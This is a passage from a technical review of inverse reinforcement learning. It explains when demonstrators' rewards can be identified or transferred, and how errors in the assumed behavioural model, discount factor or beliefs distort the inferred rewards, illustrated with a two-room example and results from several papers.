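| γ = 0.55 | 0.05 | 21,000 |
| Door out of A sticks once in 100 attempts | 0.003 | millions |

Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of singular values, which measure how close a matrix is to having a lower rank. Rolland and colleagues use them to say how accurately the observer must know the transitions. If every estimated transition matrix is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the rank condition is certain to hold when the second-smallest singular value exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$. This allows an error of up to 1 with the actions swapped, but less than 0.003 with the sticking door.

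The swap is the most informative setting in the table, but it carries a risk that changing the discount factor doesn't. All these results assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. If the demonstrator instead values arriving in B, whichever action leads there, it will still end there 80% of the time after the swap. The observer will then wrongly infer that $g = 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77$, which is a reward for beginning steps in B. The rank test can't detect this error, because it checks only the environments. Changing the discount factor doesn't change what the actions do, so the same demonstrator would end in B 80% of the time at $\gamma = 0.9$, and the observer would correctly infer that $g = 0$.

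### Why transfer can work without identification

Some rewards can't be identified no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, one that the agent's actions don't affect. A driver can't influence the weather, for example, so adding any amount to the reward for every rainy step has no effect on the driving. An observer could therefore watch drivers in a hundred cities without learning how much they dislike rain, but wouldn't need to know this to predict how they will drive in another city.

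Rolland and colleagues' condition for successful transfer follows this reasoning. Two demonstrators' records are enough to predict behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing another demonstrator there would not narrow the reward further. Equivalently, adding the third environment to the matrix must raise the matrix's rank by exactly $|S|$, the number of unknown state values that environment adds. Every reward that fits the first two records then leads to the same soft-optimal policy in the third environment.

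Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent in one of four directions. The reward was never identifiable, but four demonstrators who had experienced different mixtures of wind were enough to predict the best behaviour under a new mixture. They suspect that the number of demonstrators needed depends on the number of wind directions.

Their other example is an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. With two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, but the records still determined the firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment. For $d$ linear features, the rank test requires a rank of $2|S|+d-1$ if the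 features can express a constant reward, and $2|S|+d$ if they can't, in which case the observer can recover even the reward's additive constant. The firm's matrix had the full rank of 803, and the method recovered the exact weights.

Transfer to a new discount factor is easier still. Behaviour at two discount factors in one environment is enough to predict behaviour at any third if some action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions. This means that taking that action just before or just after any other gives the same probabilities for where the agent ends up. An action that leaves the state unchanged, such as *stay* in the two-room world, always meets this condition.

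### Choosing which environments to watch

An experimenter who can design the environments can narrow the reward down further. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) imagine a psychologist who rearranges a maze to find out what a mouse wants. They assume a perfectly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. Such an agent's behaviour never reveals the scale of its reward or any constant added to it, but they regard both as merely a choice of units. The experimenter can remove the remaining ambiguity by trying the right environments.

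If the experimenter can set the transitions freely, Amin and Singh can identify the reward from few environments. They pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its current state forever or move permanently to the partner state. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the best state or the worst. The agent is indifferent at some probability of reaching the best state, and that probability is the current state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if the agent accepts the gamble only when its chance of reaching the best state is above 70%, the reward is 0.7.

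The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, for $d$ states and an error of $\varepsilon$, because one environment can test all the states in parallel. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. If the agent is soft-optimal, two are usually enough, because the frequencies of its choices also reveal how strong its preferences are.

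An experimenter can build walls but can't teleport a mouse, so only some environments are available. Amin and Singh propose choosing, at each step, the available environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of remaining rewards. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as much.

The experiments used mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings left the inferred reward wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. More mazes help because they make a mouse choose between rewards. If it passes through one rewarding square on its way to a better one, its path reveals nothing about the first square's reward until a wall separates the routes to the two squares.

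### Rewards that depend only on the state

A single demonstrator can be enough if the observer restricts the form of the reward. If the reward depends only on the room where a step begins, ending in B brings no immediate reward, so $1.39 - 0.5g = 0$ and $r(B) - r(A) = g = 2.77$.

Cao and colleagues show when such a reward exists and when it is unique. Comparing any two actions $a$ and $a_0$ in a state, the immediate reward cancels, so the future must explain the whole preference:

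$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s'|s,a) - P(s'|s,a_0)\big]\,v(s').$$

With more than two actions, there are more equations than unknown values, so many policies have no solution. This can happen even with two actions, as it does for the third demonstrator in the two-room world, who moves with probability 0.8 from either room. Its choices in A imply that B is worth 2.77 more than A, and its choices in B imply the opposite, so no state-only reward fits. But finding a solution doesn't confirm that the reward depends only on the state. The first demonstrator may get its reward for ending in B, even though a state-only reward fits its record.

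If a solution exists, it is unique up to a constant unless some non-constant function of the state has the same expected next value under every action. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues express the uniqueness condition as a chain of links between states. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either, depending on the action, and the chain must include every state. The condition fails for a person who alternates between days at work and evenings at home. Their choices at work affect only what kind of evening they have, and their choices at home affect only what kind of day follows, so the observer can't tell whether they prefer work to home.

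Rolland and colleagues point out that the condition is the same as the one for two discount factors. In any environment where demonstrations under two discount factors would determine any reward, a single demonstrator is enough if we correctly assume that the reward depends only on the state.

Assuming that reward depends only on the state is credible when only outcomes matter, as for a mouse looking for food in a small maze. It is less credible for a driver, who pays for fuel and dislikes braking hard. The assumption must also specify whether the reward depends on the room where a step starts or the room where it ends. For the first demonstrator, B is worth 2.77 more than A in the first case and 1.39 more in the second. If the actions swap effects and the reward stays with the room, both versions predict that the demonstrator will choose B 80% of the time. At a discount factor of $\gamma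 = 0.9$, however, the first version predicts 92% and the second still predicts 80%.

Adversarial IRL, which trains a reward against a classifier, separates a transferable reward from potential shaping by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Kang shows that this separation also requires deterministic transitions, data that cover a sufficiently connected environment, and training that reaches its exact equilibrium.

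### Fixing the reward of one action

Fixing the reward of an anchor action, as economists do, leaves every other reward free to depend on the action. Write $a_s$ for the anchor in state $s$. The soft-optimal formula and the Bellman equation together give

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log \pi(a_s|s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\,|\,s,a_s\big].$$

The observer knows everything on the right except $V$. The equation has the same form as the one for an agent that always takes the anchor action, so it has exactly one solution. Kang presents this proof, with the anchor's reward set to zero. Once the observer has $V$, they can use the policy to compute $Q$, then subtract the discounted next value to get every other reward.

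If *stay* is the anchor and the observer knows that staying is worth 0 in A and 2.39 in B, then $V(A) = 1.61 + 0.5\,V(A) = 3.22$ and $V(B) = 2.39 + 0.22 + 0.5\,V(B) = 5.22$, so $g = 2$. These correct anchor values give a prediction of 65% after the swap, whereas assuming that staying is worth nothing in either room gave 1.5%.

An error in the anchor's assumed payoff is harmless if it is the same in every state, because it only adds a constant to the whole reward. The economist therefore has to defend how the payoff is assumed to vary across states, not the claim that it is zero. Rust's anchor, replacing a bus engine, is easy to defend because the economist can look up the price of a new engine. "Doing nothing" is often a worse anchor because it is rarely equally pleasant in every state. For example, a driver is comfortable doing nothing on an empty motorway but not at a red light.

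### Obtaining reward labels

An observer who can ask for a few rewards doesn't have to assume an anchor. One reward label in each state, combined with the demonstrator's choices, determines the whole reward function. In the two-room world, labels for staying in A and staying in B would replace the anchor above.

When behaviour doesn't help in this way, the learner has to choose which transitions to label with rewards. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) uses successor features to make this choice. Its method, SURE, starts with a fixed set of transitions without rewards and can request a limited number of labels. It fits a conservative reward model to the labels it has, fills in the missing rewards, and trains a policy by offline reinforcement learning. It then uses the policy to choose which transitions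 to label next.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall is at most the sum of two terms. One depends only on the fixed transitions, so labels can't reduce it. The other is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^*}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]},$$

where $\sigma$ is the reward model's uncertainty and $d^*$ describes how often the best policy visits each state and action. Labels are therefore most useful where the model is uncertain and the best policy would go. Nobody knows $d^*$ in advance, so SURE takes the transitions that currently look most valuable as targets. The product $\Psi(s,a)^\top\Phi(s',a')$ estimates how strongly the current policy's path from $(s,a)$ leads towards a target $(s',a')$. Averaging over the targets and mixing in the distribution of the data gives a weight $\rho(s,a)$, and SURE labels the transition with the highest score:

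$$\rho(s,a)\,\frac{\sigma(s,a)^2}{1+\sigma(s,a)^2}.$$

The table shows the percentage of states each rule had to label to reach 95% of the return possible with every state labeled, based on 50 trials.

| Task | SURE | Best competing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 0.32% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 0.64% |
| Running cheetah | 0.71% | 2.49% |

On a smaller navigation task, SURE needed labels for 3.17% of the transitions. Even 0.15% of the large maze's four million transitions is about 6,000 labels, which a simulator can easily supply but is a lot to ask of a person. Both parts of the score matter. Using uncertainty alone took 18.6 times as many labels as SURE in the large maze, and using successor features alone took 5.8 times as many on the cheetah. SURE also needed far fewer labels than random selection when Zhang and colleagues replaced the offline learning algorithm with each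 of two others.

SURE is designed to find a good policy, so it leaves the reward uncertain in places a good policy would avoid. Those places may matter in another environment. SURE also learns the reward of whoever supplies the labels. BASIS, which learns its cumulants from rewarded practice, has a similar limitation. Learning a particular driver's reward requires labels from that driver, on the same scale as the reward behind the driving.

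### Picking one reward from those that remain

An observer who needs a single reward but has no more data and no credible restriction has to choose one. The oldest rule, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, picks the reward that maximises the margin between the value of each observed action and the next best action, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the reward's size.

Suppose a perfectly optimal demonstrator always heads for B, and the reward depends on the room where a step ends and lies between −1 and 1. The margin is then $r(B)-r(A)$ in each room, so the rule maximises

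$$2\big[r(B)-r(A)\big] - \lambda\big[|r(A)|+|r(B)|\big].$$

The learned reward is 1 for B and −1 for A when $\lambda$ is below 2, and zero for both when $\lambda$ is above 2. The demonstrations determine which room gets the higher reward, and the penalty and the limits determine everything else.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use several imperfect demonstrators, a limit on how far each falls short of the best possible return, and a known bad policy. Each limit rules out some rewards. From the rest, they choose the reward under which the average demonstrator beats the bad policy by the most. Optional constraints make actions that no demonstrator took look worse, or use information about which demonstrators are better.

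In one test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. With one demonstrator, the truly best policy scored 0.389 below the policy that was optimal under the inferred reward. With 20 demonstrators, this gap fell to 0.043, while the gap for a maximum-entropy method remained at about 0.55. In another test, where a language model had to call arithmetic tools, the learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for a constant reward.

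The choice of baseline can, however, change the answer completely. Suppose the first demonstrator in the two-room world starts in A, and its return is known to be within 0.2 of the best possible. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, and the discounted visits also sum to 1. If the baseline acts at random, the rule puts the whole reward on staying in B. If the baseline always stays where it is, the rule puts the whole reward on moving out of A, and the best policy is then to go back and forth forever.

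Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose the policy with the smallest average loss over a bounded set of the rewards that fit. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over the set equals its return under the average reward. The agent can therefore plan with a single reward, the centroid of the set. Using an arbitrary reward that fits would work only if it happened to be close to the true one, while guarding against the worst one can make the agent too cautious and is generally hard to compute.

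The average depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving every reward between −1 and 1 the same weight favours some policies over others. If all four rewards in the two-room world are drawn uniformly from this range, always staying is optimal 14% of the time, while each of the other three fixed policies is optimal 29% of the time. They reshape the set of rewards so that no policy has an advantage before the observer sees any demonstrations. They also derive formulas for the centroid under three models of behaviour, including perfect and soft optimality, and give an efficient way to estimate it from demonstrations alone.

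This makes the choice principled, but it still depends on the bounds of the set. Suppose an observer of the first demonstrator averages over all values of $g$ between 0 and 4. The average reward has $g = 2$, and an agent that plans with it after the actions swap effects heads for B. If the observer averages over values between −4 and 4 instead, the average reward has $g = 0$ and the agent heads for A.

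## What happens when the demonstrator is modelled wrongly?

New environments, reward labels and restrictions on the reward's form reduce the number of rewards that fit a demonstrator's behaviour. But whether a reward fits depends on the observer's behavioural model, an assumed rule for how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. If the demonstrator follows a different rule, more data can make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

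### Two Bellman equations for the same behaviour

Even observers who agree that a demonstrator is soft-optimal have to decide how it values the future. Filos and colleagues count only future rewards in $Q$, while maximum-entropy models also count future entropy bonuses. Suppose an observer has fitted a $Q$ that reproduces the demonstrator's choices. The two Bellman equations then give two rewards:

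$$r_{\text{plain}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')\Big], \qquad r_{\text{ent}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Here $V$ includes the bonuses, so $V(s) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\log\pi(a|s)$ for every action. Averaging this over the demonstrator's actions gives $V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)Q(s,a) + \lambda H(s)$, where $H(s)$ is the entropy of its choice in $s$. The two rewards therefore differ by

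$$r_{\text{plain}}(s,a) - r_{\text{ent}}(s,a) = \gamma\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(s')\big].$$

For the first demonstrator in the two-room world, this is 0.25 for every action, which is harmless. In general the difference is not potential shaping. With $F(s) = -\lambda H(s)$, it equals

$$\lambda H(s) + \Big(F(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s')\big]\Big).$$

The bracket is potential shaping, but $\lambda H(s)$ is an extra reward for being in states where the demonstrator's choices are unpredictable.

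This extra reward can change the best policy. Suppose a new demonstrator stays 55% of the time in A and 95% of the time in B, so that the entropy is 0.69 in A and 0.20 in B. With $\lambda = 1$ and the logarithms of the probabilities as $Q$, the rewards are:

| Room | Action | Probability | Reward, with entropy bonus in Q | Reward, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.55 | −0.60 | −0.25 |
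| A | move | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.70 |
| B | stay | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | move | 0.05 | −3.00 | −2.65 |

An agent in A that maximises the first reward should go to B and stay there, which is worth −0.85, compared with −1.20 for never leaving A. An agent in A that maximises the second reward should stay in A, which is worth −0.51, compared with −0.65 for going to B. Each reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly under its own Bellman equation.

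Whether to count the entropy term depends partly on the purpose. Rawat and Rust explain that, in the economists' account, the term is the average benefit a person gets from acting on passing reasons that the observer can't see. Someone measuring how well off the person is should count that benefit, but someone training a robot should leave it out because the robot won't have those reasons. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason for people to value entropy itself. Skalse and Abate suggest one: a traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several connections.

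### Errors that do little harm and errors that do a lot

Skalse and Abate also analyse the case where an observer assumes one behavioural model and the demonstrator follows another. They call the observer's model robust to this error if the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter criterion requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

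Both soft-optimal models, with and without the entropy bonus, pass the stricter test only if the sole error is in the temperature, which just rescales the reward. The model that assumes perfect optimality isn't robust to any error at all.

The weaker test allows more kinds of demonstrator, because Skalse and Abate's model without the bonus still finds the right optimal policies for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A driver who is more careless at night than by day would qualify. An entropy-seeking demonstrator might not. The one in the table stays in A 55% of the time, although leaving is best under the reward in the fourth column.

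Errors in the discount factor are much more dangerous. Suppose the first demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.5 and the reward that makes B worth 2 more than A. The observer knows the rewards for staying in each room but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The anchor calculation then gives $V(A) = 1.61 + 0.9\,V(A) = 16.1$ and $V(B) = 2.39 + 0.22 + 0.9\,V(B) = 26.1$, so the observer thinks B is worth 10 more than A.

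| | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reward | 0 | 0.39 | 2.39 | 2 |
| Inferred reward | 0 | −7.61 | 2.39 | 10 |

An agent that maximises the inferred reward with the demonstrator's real discount factor will go to A and stay there, which is the opposite of what the demonstrator wants. A test of imitation might not reveal the mistake. If a soft-optimal learner also planned with a discount factor of 0.9, the two errors would cancel and it would head for B 80% of the time, as the demonstrator does.

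If the observer had assumed 0.51, the inferred reward would have the wrong optimal policy only if B were actually worth over 136 more than A. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers such extreme rewards. On their scale of disagreement from 0 to 1, no wrong discount factor, however close to the right one, guarantees an error below 0.5 unless actions have no influence on the next state. Rewards that are 0.5 apart on this scale are nearly unrelated.

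The same bound applies to errors in the transition probabilities, which Skalse and Abate illustrate with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to step right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function might give 1 for any of the three rightward moves and −1 for any leftward one. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal move right, with the signs reversed for moves left. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. Without the slipping, the first favours going right and the second favours going left. An observer who didn't know that the grid was slippery would conclude that the demonstrator likes moving straight right, when it might dislike doing so.

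Even with the right model, a small error in the estimated policy can reverse the inferred preference. For example, this happens if a demonstrator heads for B 51% of the time but the observer's sample shows 49%. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model avoids this problem, but their proof relies on rewards close to zero, so requiring rewards to have a minimum size would exclude their counterexamples.

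These theorems describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but more accurate models reduced them. Rawat and Rust report that the discount factor can also be inferred from behaviour under certain restrictions on the reward. This still assumes that the discount factor is constant, whereas much psychological evidence suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows.

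### Why the observer can't simply learn the behavioural model

An observer might try to infer the demonstrator's errors along with its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why behaviour alone is not enough for this. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, any function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

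Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. For a demonstrator who always heads for B, the following pairs all fit:

| How the demonstrator chooses | Its reward | What would help it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the best policy | 1 for ending in B | Take it to B |
| Finds the worst policy | −1 for ending in B | Take it to A |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action it takes, 0 for others | Repeat its actions |
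| Follows a fixed habit | 0 for everything | Nothing |

Changing how the rooms connect can't distinguish the first two explanations, because in any environment the worst policy for a reward is the best one for its negative. Likewise, reversing the signs of both $Q$ and $\lambda$ in the soft-optimal formula leaves every probability unchanged. Soft-optimal methods exclude the second explanation by assuming a positive temperature.

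Modelling the demonstrator wrongly could lead to large regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the return a policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward. Since every reward fits the behaviour, the helper can't rule that reward out.

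Preferring simple explanations does not favour the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A program for any pair that fits needs only a short addition, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The habit explanation is close to this minimum because describing it takes only a short addition to the policy. A realistic account of a person takes a longer program because it must also describe their biases. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to a program's length.

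This part of the argument isn't fully formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. Simplicity can still help predict what a person will do, but it is difficult to divide that prediction into what the person wants and how they choose.

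### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that it can't get from observations. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. An observer could use such judgements to infer that someone who keeps losing at chess is trying to win and playing badly. Agreement gives the observer evidence beyond the behaviour itself, though it doesn't prove that the judgements are right.

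An observer could also first watch people in tasks where the reward is known, learn a model of how they plan, and use it to infer unknown rewards in other tasks. This assumes that people make the same kinds of errors in both sets of tasks. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

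A third approach assumes that the errors have a particular form. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, infer people's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. This avoids some serious mistakes but doesn't always recover the reward. Suppose a demonstrator receives a reward of 2.77 for each step that begins in B but considers only the immediate reward of each action. Both actions in a room give the same immediate reward, so it chooses at random. An observer who assumes that it plans ahead will wrongly conclude that it doesn't care about B. Knowing that it is short-sighted would prevent this mistake, but the observer still couldn't learn what B is worth to it.

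The limits that Kim and colleagues place on each demonstrator's shortfall assume less about the errors. A reward $r$ fits demonstrator $k$ if

$$\max_{d}\; r^\top d - r^\top d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k,$$

where $d_k$ gives the demonstrator's discounted visits to each state and action, scaled to sum to 1, and the maximum covers the visits that any policy could produce. The limit $\epsilon_k$ is a normative assumption, and everything depends on it. With rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1, a limit of 1 allows every reward, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

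A limit that is too strict excludes the true reward. Suppose the first demonstrator starts in A and is rewarded only for staying in B. It earns 0.32, which is 0.18 less than the best policy's 0.50. A limit of 0.2 keeps the true reward, but a limit of 0.1 excludes it and leaves only rewards under which the demonstrator loses less through its lapses than it really does. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

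When the limits are correct, several imperfect demonstrators can reveal more than any one of them. Kim and colleagues prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour, and their limits are small, the best behaviour is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. They also construct cases where this guarantee becomes arbitrarily good while maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error.

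One test in their grid with 20 shortcuts used demonstrators of increasing skill, from one who knew a single shortcut to one who knew all 20. As the number of demonstrators grew from one to 20, the shortfall of the truly best policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.428 to 0.002, compared with a fall from 0.594 to 0.330 with a maximum-entropy method. The maximum-entropy method treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour, so demonstrators who missed a shortcut counted as evidence against that shortcut. In the arithmetic test with a language model, each demonstrator could use only one of five tools. The learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with five.

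### Preferences or beliefs?

A demonstrator can also plan perfectly with false beliefs. For example, one might get a reward of 1.39 for each step that ends in A, but believe that *stay* and *move* have each other's effects. With probability 0.8, it picks the action it thinks leads to A, but that action leads to B. Its record is identical to the first demonstrator's, so an observer would conclude that it likes B.

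In the two-room world, the demonstrator would notice its mistake after one step, but mistaken beliefs about rare events, such as the risk of a crash, can last for years. Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Without it, an observer of the two-room world has to infer nine numbers (four rewards, four beliefs about where the actions lead, and a discount factor) from only two that the demonstrator's behaviour supplies.

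Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe research by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who can reasonably be assumed to want to win the game. With this reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, where players serve reveals how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. If players might also have an unknown taste for serving wide, the same serves couldn't reveal both that taste and their beliefs.

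Information that only the demonstrator has causes a similar problem. Suppose the door out of A is locked on one step in five, and a demonstrator who can see the lock leaves whenever the door is open. An observer who can't see the lock records the demonstrator leaving 80% of the time and infers that leaving is worth 1.39 more than staying. The demonstrator's actual preference could be stronger by any amount. In their review of travel models, Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can absorb recording errors and unavailable routes in this way. They add that habits and hidden information can invalidate a model whose state leaves them out.

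### Successor features fitted to people

In $Q = \Psi^\top w$, a person's choice depends on the successor features $\Psi$ that the person expects. ITD fits $\Psi$ to what actually followed in the recordings, so it assumes rational expectations. It may therefore assign a negative weight on bridges to a driver who avoids an empty bridge because of an old report of roadworks. If every driver has heard the same report, ITD can build the error into the shared cumulants, where it will look like a property of the bridge.

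ITD also uses the same discount factor for all demonstrators. The two people who share a reward end in B 80% and 90% of the time because their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5 for both and a single cumulant for ending in B, ITD gives them different preference weights, 1.39 and 2.19, even though they differ only in patience.

A learner that only reuses other drivers' policies doesn't need accurate estimates of their preferences, because it evaluates each $\Psi^k$ with its own preference weights. But it does need $\Psi^k to predict what those policies actually lead to. If a driver's beliefs are false, the cloning loss may pull $\Psi^k$ towards the outcomes the driver expected, and the learner would then rely on the same wrong predictions.

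It makes sense to fit human data several times, with and without the entropy bonus and with a range of discount factors, and to distrust any preference that changes sign between fits. Neither agreement between the fits nor accuracy on held-out trips would rule out an error they all share, such as overlooking a driver's false belief. Tran and colleagues regard such accuracy as evidence that a method can predict trips by the same people on the same network. To test whether it has recovered preferences, they recommend interventions or data generated from known preferences. Telling the driver who avoids the bridge that the roadworks have finished would be a better test than recording another thousand trips.
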